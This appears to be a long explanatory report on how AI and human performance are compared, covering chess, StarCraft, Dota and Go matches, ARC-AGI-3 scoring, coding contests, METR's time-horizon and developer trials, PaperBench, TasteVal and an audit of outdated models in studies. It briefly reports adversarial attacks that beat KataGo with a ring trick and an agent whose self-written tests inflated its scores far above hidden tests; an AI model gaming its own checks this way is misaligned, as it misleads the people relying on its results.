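By 2017 the incumbent in chess was Stockfish, a free program that volunteers maintain and one of the strongest players in the world. That December Google DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, which had learned chess only by playing itself, had beaten Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the settings used in its match against AlphaZero. Each side had exactly one minute per move, but Stockfish's programmers had designed it to save time on easy moves and spend it on hard ones. Stockfish had one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, far too little for the 64 processor threads it was running. The version was a year old and had no opening book. AlphaZero ran on Google's specialised chips, which made the two sides' computing power hard to compare.

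DeepMind published a rematch in *Science* a year later. AlphaZero and Stockfish played 1,000 games with three hours per side plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish had much more memory than in the first match and a setup modelled on the computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

Chess ratings offer a way to compare the two results. If a player scores a share *s* of the available points, with a draw worth half a point, the implied rating lead is:

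lead = 400 × log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*))

AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and 57.45% in the second, so its lead fell from 100 rating points to 52. Stockfish's handicap in the first match, in 2017, had exaggerated AlphaZero's lead but hadn't changed the winner. The change in settings may not explain the whole drop, since strong programs draw more often when they have longer to think. AlphaZero also won matches in which Stockfish had an opening book, and others in which AlphaZero had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

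### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

Input and output matter far more in video games, where a fast and precise player has an advantage. In StarCraft II, two players build armies and fight in real time on a map much larger than the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, in private matches, winning five games to none against each. It could observe the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides from both players, while a person has to move the camera. For a live match in January 2019, DeepMind used a version that also had to move the camera, and MaNa won.

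AlphaStar may have lost the live game because its view of the map had changed, but other things had changed as well, and one game is not enough to tell how much each mattered. The new version had trained for only seven days, about half as long as the earlier ones. MaNa also had five games of experience by then. In those closed-door games he had met a different version of AlphaStar each time, so a weakness he noticed in one game might be gone in the next. In the live game he found that the program pulled its army home whenever he threatened its base with a few units, and he repeated the threat until he was strong enough to win.

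DeepMind's later results are better evidence. In October 2019 it reported in *Nature* that a new version of AlphaStar, restricted to a camera view and a limited speed of action, had played anonymously on the game's public ladder and ranked above 99.8% of active players. That is still below the level of the world's best professionals.

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five, in which each player controls one hero. Canaan and colleagues write that OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, received the health and attack strength of every visible unit as numbers, while a person has to click on the units one by one to see these. OpenAI gave the program a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, roughly that of a person, but its five heroes still coordinated their attacks in ways that seemed impossible for a human team. It had also played about 45,000 years of games against itself.

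OpenAI Five lost to professionals in 2018 and beat the world champions, OG, in April 2019. Both teams in the OG match had to choose from 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes. This shared restriction favoured the program, which had trained on those 17, while OG could not use much of what it knew about the others.

OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games, but one team beat it ten times in a row. If every team had a 0.6% chance of winning each game, the chance of any particular run of ten wins would be 0.006¹⁰, or about 6 in 10²³, so that team must have found a weakness. The 99.4% is mostly an average over teams with little experience of the program, so it is little evidence of how the program would do against people who had practised against it for months.

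### What happened when people could study a Go program

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 in 2016. DeepMind retired AlphaGo the next year without releasing it, so outsiders could not look for its weaknesses. They could with KataGo, a free program that uses similar methods and is stronger than any human in ordinary play.

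Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker learned from repeated games against KataGo, which stayed fixed throughout. They report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that the attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The attacker won by leading KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring from outside, not by playing better Go in general. KataGo did not detect the threat to the ring until it was too late to save it. People could learn the trick as well. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, won 14 of 15 games with it, without computer help during play.

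KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two of their own. One alternated between training a new attacker and retraining the defender against it, and the other used a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. New attackers won 91% of games against the developers' updated version, 81% against the repeatedly retrained defender, and 78% against the different network. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

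KataGo was still superhuman in ordinary games, since a professional who had never heard of the ring trick would almost certainly have lost to it. The attackers also had the advantage of playing millions of practice games against a frozen opponent. Nobody can do that with Lee Sedol, who might have blind spots too. But a professional who lost a large group this way would be on guard in the next game, while the fixed version of KataGo kept losing to the same trick.

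A first match therefore measures how well a program does against people who don't know it. Among human players, the advantage of being unfamiliar wears off as rivals study a new champion's games. Deep Blue stopped playing before rivals could do this, and the early AlphaStar changed from game to game. Developers can already study the challengers' published games, so a match on more equal terms would give the challengers the finished program weeks in advance and forbid the developers to change it.

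### ARC-AGI-3 and its human baseline

Using games that neither side has seen can make preparation more equal. The ARC Prize Foundation, an American nonprofit that makes reasoning tests, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with 135 small puzzle games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't help.

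The ARC Prize Foundation collected the human baseline in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by recruiting 486 members of the public, with no special training, to a test centre in San Francisco. Each received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game solved, and had one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level, and sent the other games back to their designers.

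An AI's score depends on how many actions it needs. For each level, the baseline *h* is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. If the AI takes *a* actions, it scores:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline to finish a level gets 25% for it, and one that fails the level gets nothing. Unusually efficient play earns a small bonus, but the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%. Later levels count for more, so an AI that fails only the last of five levels can score at most 67% on that game.

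At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and the foundation contrasted such scores with humans' ability to solve 100% of the games. The two figures measure different things, since the 100% means that at least two people finished each game, which was a condition for including it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, where individual testers completed every level in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

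The forum user momom2 objected to the headline for this reason, and estimated from the published graphs that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester at 48% on the public games. Comparing 100% with 0.5% therefore overstated the gap between the average person and the best model by roughly a factor of two, though the real gap was still enormous.

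### Two scores for the same model

Some of that gap came from the software around the models. ARC Prize's standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only its visible reply. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI compares this to having to work out the game again with each action. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

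ARC Prize now reports two scores, each from a different setup. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal software, and the model must write down any information it will need later. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that each company built for its own models. Neither gives the model extra tools such as a code interpreter.

| Model | Standard setup | With the company's memory features |
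|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini and the standard score for Claude. Claude's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the setup, but the score is too high to be the standard one. All the scores except GPT-5.6 Sol's are for the 55 games that ARC Prize keeps private for testing commercial models.

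Which model scores highest depends on the setup. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points on the standard setup, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 2 points with memory features. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, each score comes from a single run, so the 2-point lead could be chance.

The 99.9% that OpenAI advertised for GPT-6 Astra in September required both a better model and a better memory. Memory features added 37 points to the score, but GPT-5.6 Sol had similar features in OpenAI's test and reached only 38.3%. The technology site The Next Web was therefore only partly right when it replied with an article titled *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* ("harness" is another word for the scaffold).

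The standard setup is useful for comparing models with each other, because they all run in the same software. ARC Prize also argues that a truly general AI should be able to cope with it. The score with memory features gives a more closely matched comparison with people, because the people in San Francisco could remember their thoughts and plans from one move to the next.

Even with the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% is well above OpenAI's 48% estimate for the average tester. The comparison is rough because the 48% is for the public games. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize says in its testing policy that they are harder than the private games it uses to test commercial models.

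With memory features, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the scoring counts only actions, and a model can think with no time limit before each one. The human testers had about 20 minutes per game and earned their bonus for solving games, not for saving actions, so it often made sense for them to try something and see what happened. If the bonus had rewarded using fewer actions, the human baseline might have been harder to beat.

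The two sides also differed in cost and possibly in preparation. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses. The human participants did not know what test they were taking, but AI companies have had the public games since March and could have trained their models on similar ones. The ARC-AGI-3 paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the earlier ARC tests' number code for colours without having seen it in the instructions, which is evidence that material from those tests had reached the model. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tried to limit the benefit of such training by making the private games different from the public ones.

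The people who set the baseline were also not champions. These games have no champions, because anyone who practises one is no longer seeing it for the first time. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% therefore means it learned unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as the typical person who completed each level. It does not show how the model would compare with the world's best puzzle solvers, and the cap on scores would hide much of any difference.

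Preparation by a human designer can also raise a score considerably. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built around a free Chinese model for ARC Prize's open competition. It ran for nine hours on a single graphics card with no internet connection. The agent tested ideas about each game's rules in short bursts of moves, and saved confirmed rules, rejected rules and useful code in files it could consult later. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup, though not on the same set of games. ARC Prize keeps agents like this off its official leaderboard because their scores also reflect the intelligence of the people who designed them.

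## Why do contests, timed tests and real projects rank AI and programmers differently?

In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world's leading programming contest for university students, one more than the best student team. Two months earlier METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had reported that experienced programmers took 19% longer to do work on their own projects when they could use AI. Both results can be right, because the tasks were different. Contest problems are new to both sides and come with a complete description and an automatic judge. A change to a real project has to fit code that its maintainers, the people who decide what goes into it, may have known for years. METR's trial also compared programmers' work with and without AI, so it did not rank AI against people.

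### Programming contests

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives each team of three students one computer and five hours, with penalties for wrong or slow submissions, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Computer Science Team Achieves Best-Ever Finish at Programming Contest World Finals*. At the 2025 World Finals in Baku, 139 teams had 12 problems, and only fully correct programs counted.

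OpenAI's system had the same problem PDF and five hours as the human teams and sent its programs to an official judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Its first submission was right on 11 problems, and the hardest took nine submissions, according to OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad (quoted in Willison, 2025). The models could run their code but had no internet access. Under the usual ICPC rule, each rejected attempt at a problem that a team later solves adds 20 minutes to its total time, so eight rejections would have added 160 minutes. But total time only breaks ties between teams that have solved the same number of problems, so a team that solves 12 ranks above one that solves 11 regardless of penalties.

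Google entered Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which solved 10 problems and would have come second. In *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, Lin and Cheng (2025) describe several agents working on each problem, running tests and building on one another's attempts, which three students sharing one keyboard can't do. Gemini had the same amount of time as the students but not the same hardware, and Lin and Cheng don't say how much computing power it used. The ICPC confirmed that Gemini's solutions were correct but did not check the system that produced them.

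The Japanese contest site AtCoder holds finals in two divisions. In the algorithm division, contestants look for exact solutions to mathematical problems. In the heuristic division, they work on a single open-ended problem and keep improving their score until time runs out. In the 2025 heuristic final, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak (known as Psyho) beat a model that OpenAI had specially adapted, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). He won by about 9.5% after ten hours, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). An agent from Japan's Sakana AI later finished ahead of 804 people in one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests, using $1,300 of computing.

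OpenAI won both divisions in 2026, at finals that it also sponsored. The heuristic final ran over two days. Contestants had to wait five minutes between submissions but faced no penalty for resubmitting, according to the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*. Resubmitting without penalty helps a system that can write and check many variants more than it helps a person. But the final ranking used only each contestant's last submission, on inputs not used for the provisional scores. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score.

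In the seven-hour algorithm final, OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The system had no internet access and ran a model comparable to GPT-5.6 in a small scaffold that let it use more computing on each problem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). It needed about three hours and several failed attempts to solve one of the two hardest problems. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that six months earlier the company's systems could not have solved most of the problems.

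| Contest | Time | Best human result | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC 2025 | 5 hours | 11 of 12 problems | 12 of 12 problems |
| AtCoder heuristic 2025 | 10 hours | 1.81 trillion points | 1.65 trillion points |
| AtCoder algorithm 2026 | 7 hours | 4,300 points | 8,300 points |
| IOI 2026 | Same limit for both | 498.27 of 600 points | 535.4 of 600 points |

The last row is the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports that a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model, built for this contest, worked under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. Special training raised a smaller Nemotron model's score on the 2025 problems from 130 points to 291. The trained model reached 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3,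 when software made it generate many solutions, test them and refine the best. More than half of the total improvement came from using this software, which did not change the model.

Contest times are easy to misread because they can include time spent on other problems. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), a Chinese report on an informal test, compares the 12 and a half minutes GPT-6.2 Astra took on a problem from the site Codeforces with a contest winner's 109. The winner's time ran from the start of a contest with seven problems, and he had finished an easier version of this one at minute 70. He then spent about 39 minutes on the hard version, which is roughly three times as long as the model took, rather than almost nine. That leaves out whatever he had learned from the easier version. He was also the only one of 519 contestants to solve the hard one. In the same test,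 Claude Opus 5.5 returned no program, only a command to run a script that would have checked its idea. The testers had switched off its tools, so this result is poor evidence about its ability.

### Turning human time into an AI score

A contest shows who is ahead on a fixed set of problems, but not how large a job an AI can finish. METR's *time horizon* measures that in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, which ranged from recognising a type of file in three seconds to projects of eight hours or more. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length, *t*. Each AI then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

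chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *h* is the time horizon. When a task's length equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and the chance of success is 50%. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's o3, one of the best models when the paper came out, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. This doesn't mean that it worked for 110 minutes or could reliably replace a person for that long. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed 80% of the time, are four to six times shorter. If o3's is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and o3 would succeed on 80% of 22-minute tasks, half of 110-minute tasks and 22% of eight-hour tasks.

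The human times are also incomplete. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and only those successes count towards a task's length. If the people who failed would eventually have finished, but slowly, the tasks take a typical professional longer than listed, and the estimate of the AI's horizon is too low. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

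A larger uncertainty is whose completion times to use. METR gave some fixes from its own codebase to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The contractors could program, but they were new to the codebase, as an AI usually is, and had to find the right files, work out how the parts depend on each other, and learn unwritten conventions. A maintainer already knows all this and may recognise the cause of a fault from its description. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

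Suppose a fix takes a maintainer 10 minutes. Using that time, the formula gives o3 an 89% chance of success. A contractor would need 50 to 180 minutes for the same fix, and using those times, the formula gives o3 a 66% to 40% chance. A horizon of 110 minutes in contractor time is therefore only 6 to 22 minutes in maintainer time. The o3 figure is now out of date, but the same conversion applies to any newer horizon based on people who don't know the code.

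### When both sides have more time

The ranking can also depend on how long a test lasts, because people and AI use extra hours differently. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked both to reproduce the experiments in recent AI research papers without looking at the original code. OpenAI's o1 model took an early lead because it wrote a lot of code quickly while the people were still reading. Its score barely rose after the first hour. It was still ahead at six hours, but the people had overtaken it by 24 hours. On three papers, the people reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

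The human score was also the best of three attempts on each paper, while the AI's was an average over repeated runs. If the scores of equally able people vary at random around an average, the best of three will average 0.85 standard deviations above it. Using the best attempt is reasonable for an "expert" score, but it raises the human result. The AI scores depended on the models' instructions and setup. With standard instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% on the full set of 20 papers and o1 scored 13.2%. When the researchers stopped the models from finishing early and told them to work step by step, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%.

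Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn, who had both worked on PaperBench, published a newer comparison, *TasteVal*, in October 2026. It tested how well people and models choose experiments and interpret the results, using eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours within a 120-hour period.

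The person or model being tested described each experiment to the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported back. The agent wasn't told whether a human or a model had sent the description. This holds programming skill and speed constant, so a model gains no advantage over an expert with good ideas by programming faster.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and took the best attempt on each task as the human baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline, so it could reach in about 17 chip hours a score that took the expert 40. The uncertainty range is 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results differed so much from task to task. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per attempt on average, including the coding agent and the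 chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of it salary.

Newer models also make better use of a long budget. After the first 30 chip hours, 43% of runs by Claude Fable 5.1 still improved their result, compared with 21% of runs by the older GPT-5. The experts' one remaining advantage was in telling real improvements from chance. The strongest of them measured early on how much results varied and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

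Separating the ideas from the coding might have held the models back, so Jaffe and Sherburn also let Opus 4.8 do both jobs itself. Its efficiency relative to the experts was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the coding agent, a difference that chance could explain. They ran this check only with a model, so it doesn't show whether human experts do worse when they can't look at the code.

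TasteVal uses experimental results to determine who chose well. Anthropic's similarly named TASTE benchmark measures how often a model agrees with experienced AI safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. Other researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. On such a test, a model would lose a point for correctly preferring a proposal the experts had underrated.

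### Programmers on their own projects

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) provides evidence from real projects. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI, and paid the developers $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

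The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still believed AI had saved them about 20%. Because each developer did some tasks with AI allowed and some without, differences in skill between people can't explain the result.

Familiarity with the project probably explains part of the result. Like the maintainers of METR's own codebase, these developers knew their code well, and an assistant that works like a newcomer has least to offer such people. They were less familiar with the tools. Nearly all had used language models before, but fewer than half had used Cursor. The one participant with more than 50 hours of practice in Cursor worked faster with AI, though a single person is weak evidence that practice was the reason. The trial was closer to an as-available comparison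 than to a test of what AI could do for a well-trained user.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The uncertainty ranges were 38% less to 9% more time for returning developers and 15% less to 9% more for new recruits, so AI may have had no effect on either group or slowed it slightly.

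The follow-up had a serious selection problem. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also reduced the pay to $50 an hour, which may have changed who joined. If a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, the true average saving is 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the average saving across the remaining six is only about 8%. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but that it could not tell from its data by how much. It began redesigning the experiment.

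### Passing tests and satisfying a maintainer

Contests and most timed tests accept any program that gives the right outputs. In a real project, maintainers also have to keep working with the code. A change can pass every test and still lack documentation, duplicate existing code, break a feature that no test covers, or be so hard to read that the next programmer introduces a bug.

METR gave 18 tasks from projects in its first trial to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reported the results in August 2025. The agent's changes passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none was ready to merge into the project. Those that passed needed about 26 more minutes of work on average, roughly a third of the time people had taken to do the whole task.

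Those figures help to explain how a capable assistant can slow an expert down. Let *T* be the time a developer needs to do a task alone, *f* the time needed to repair a change that passes the tests, and *p* the share of changes that pass. If the developer has to start again whenever a change fails, delegating saves on average:

*p* × (*T* − *f*) − time spent instructing and checking

With *p* at 38% and *f* at a third of *T*, the first part is about a quarter of *T*, so delegation saves time only if writing the instructions and checking the result together take less than about a quarter as long as doing the task. Someone who knows the project well has a small *T* but may need nearly as long as anyone else to read unfamiliar code. Increasing *p* to 90% with the same repair time would raise the limit to 60% of *T*.

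In a larger review that METR published in March 2026, four maintainers from three open-source projects judged 296 AI-written changes without relying on the automatic tests. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed those tests. They also rejected some human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and METR adjusted its estimate for that. The comparison was still unequal because human contributors normally revise their code after receiving comments, while these agents had a single attempt. The result shows that test scores overstate how much AI code is ready to merge, but it doesn't show that agents are unable to produce such code.

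FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, applies this standard by grading AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison, at 49.1%. Both the task and the standard differ from those of a contest, so scoring lower than an AI that solves every contest problem does not necessarily mean being a weaker programmer.

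OpenAI's own projects show a similar pattern. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. By METR's definition, a success rate near 50% puts the horizon for this work at roughly two to four hours. That seems short, given that OpenAI's systems had beaten the world's best contestants in the summer. But if the person in the estimate is an OpenAI researcher who knows the code, the times are closer to a maintainer's, and by METR's factor of 5 to 18 the same tasks would take a newcomer 10 to 72 hours. This range is rough because the factor comes from a few fixes in one codebase. OpenAI's researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate across all their work could be quite different.

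### What "human" means when people use AI

The programmers in METR's trials worked with AI on some tasks and without it on others, so the role of the tools was clear. It is less clear in other comparisons. PaperBench's participants could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so those who overtook o1 may have had help from models much like it. TasteVal's experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments, but an AI wrote all their code. Its human baseline therefore measures human judgement combined with AI programming, which may be close to how many researchers now work.

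ISUCON is a Japanese competition in which teams have eight hours to make a web service run faster. In *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評*, whywaita (2026) explains that the organisers placed no limits on AI in 2026 and included far more components than in earlier years because they expected contestants to have coding agents. Scores from 2026 can't serve as a baseline for unaided people, and they aren't comparable with scores from earlier years.

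The choice matters most for jobs in which AI is already an ordinary tool. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) has models act as an applied scientist who builds an AI agent for a business, for example to check invoices or answer bank customers. The model has to ask a simulated client what the business needs, then write and test the agent. Each model builds three agents per task, and only the lowest score counts for each test case. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's own coding software, got the best result, 59.1%.

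A human applied scientist would probably use the same software. Suppose such scientists scored 50% without AI and 70% with it. The model alone would then beat unaided scientists by 9 percentage points and trail those using AI by 11. The first comparison shows whether the AI has overtaken a human skill, while the second shows whether an employer still gains by involving a person. A human baseline that includes AI also rises whenever the AI improves, so it means little unless researchers state which tools people had and how well they knew them.

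Tools also make a large difference to models' scores. On AppSci-Bench, GPT-5.5 scored 11.9% in the researchers' standard scaffold and 33.3% in OpenAI's own Codex. Part of that gap may reflect a larger budget, since Codex did not apply the benchmark's limits. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose similarly when models could keep their memory.

### When does one setting predict another?

A contest result should carry over to a timed test when the tasks come with complete instructions, are scored automatically and require no prior knowledge of the code. Many of METR's tasks are like this. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But models improved over time at about the same rate on both messy and tidy tasks. Progress on tidy tests may therefore be a good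 guide to the direction of progress on messier work, even though the scores overstate how well models do that work.

TasteVal gives similar evidence. In four of its tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to work out what counted as a good result. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Opus 5.0 stayed far ahead of Opus 4.5 but seemed to go from ahead of the experts to behind them. That reversal is unreliable, because the experts could see the scoring method and would probably have done worse without it too. With only four tasks, chance could also explain the falls.

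A timed test can predict results on a real project only if its human times come from people who know their code about as well as the project's own staff do. Its pass mark also has to match what a maintainer would accept, and the estimate has to include the time people spend on instructions, checking and repairs. Contractor times are appropriate for a company that hires contractors to work on unfamiliar code, but badly misleading for one deciding whether to give AI to its most experienced maintainers.

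Real work also requires someone to find out what the client wants and decide when the job is done. In AppSci-Bench, Opus 5 drew out only 65% of the requirements that the simulated client would have revealed if asked. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own tests and used them to improve its agents, its scores rose by an average of 16.9 points on those tests but only 3.2 on the benchmark's hidden tests. Contestants don't have this problem because the organisers write the tests.

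Results from real projects are just as unreliable for predicting contest results. The slowdown in METR's first trial did not indicate that an AI would win the ICPC two months later, because the trial didn't measure AI working alone on a new, fully described problem. Even within one organisation, success at one kind of work may be a poor predictor of success at another. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves its models to users.

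## Do published studies test AI that is already out of date?

METR ran its programming trial a second time with newer AI tools, which few researchers do. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, checked 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026 and found that only three had clearly rerun any tests with a newer model. In the median study, the newest model tested was 281 days old at publication. Iacono chose the studies for variety rather than at random, so the figure describes only those 40. A much larger audit also found that most studies test models well behind the best available, but the size of the gap depends heavily on guesses about when the researchers ran their tests.

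### How the audit measured the gap

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, a free index of research papers, for terms such as "large language model" and "ChatGPT". The search returned 112,303 candidates from January 2022 to early April 2026. They kept the 18,574 papers that tested at least one named language model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. They focused on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, but also kept papers from other fields. A DeepSeek model sorted the papers and extracted details from the abstracts, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers for which it was available. Two people coded a sample by hand to check the model's work.

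As a ruler they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models have any meaning. For each paper:

gap = ECI of the best model publicly available on the test date − ECI of the best model the paper tested

This can understate the gap for papers that tested several models, because one strong model makes the gap small even if the main results concern a weaker one.

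Across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated, the median gap between a paper's best model and the frontier was 10.45 points. That is about 1.3 times the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over most of this period, so 10.45 points is roughly ten months of progress. About one paper in six tested the best model available.

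The gap grew by an average of 4.07 points a year, so the models in papers improved about two-thirds as fast as the frontier. The median gap fluctuated widely, from 12.63 points for papers published in 2023 to 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 on. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was still the most common top model in newly published papers in early 2026.

### Older models, cheaper models and missing settings

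A test can fall short of the frontier because better models have come out since the tested one, or because the researchers chose a company's cheaper model when it also offered a stronger one, for example GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Gringras and Salahshoor add a third component, unreported settings, which leave readers unable to tell how well the researchers elicited the model's abilities. They report the three components separately and give no total.

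In 4,014 papers, the best model tested had a stronger sibling released within 90 days of it. The median difference between the siblings was 12.63 points, but that figure depends heavily on one release date. In 2,588 of these papers the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the audit lists as released exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own date for GPT-4 differs by one day, and using it puts the pair outside the 90-day window and lowers the median to 8.54. The difference also had to be positive, because the audit counted only papers with a stronger sibling.

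The papers gave little information about settings. Only 18.4% of full texts included the date of the test. Of those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, which lets it work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% reported whether the mode was on. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) reported every setting that applied. These figures don't show that the tests were poor, because researchers who didn't mention the reasoning mode may still have switched it on. But settings can matter as much as the choice of model, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

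Many authors didn't identify the model they tested. In 1,897 papers, the best model was named only as "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gringras and Salahshoor checked this assumption against 189 papers whose full text named the model. It had made the gap too large in 119 of them and too small in none. Leaving out every paper that mentions ChatGPT without a version reduces the overall median from 10.45 to 7.49. Assuming instead that all of them used the best model then available in ChatGPT reduces it to 2.21, but that is surely too low, since many people had only the free version.

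### Guessing when the test took place

About 94% of the test dates behind the 10.45 figure are estimates. Where a paper gave no date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

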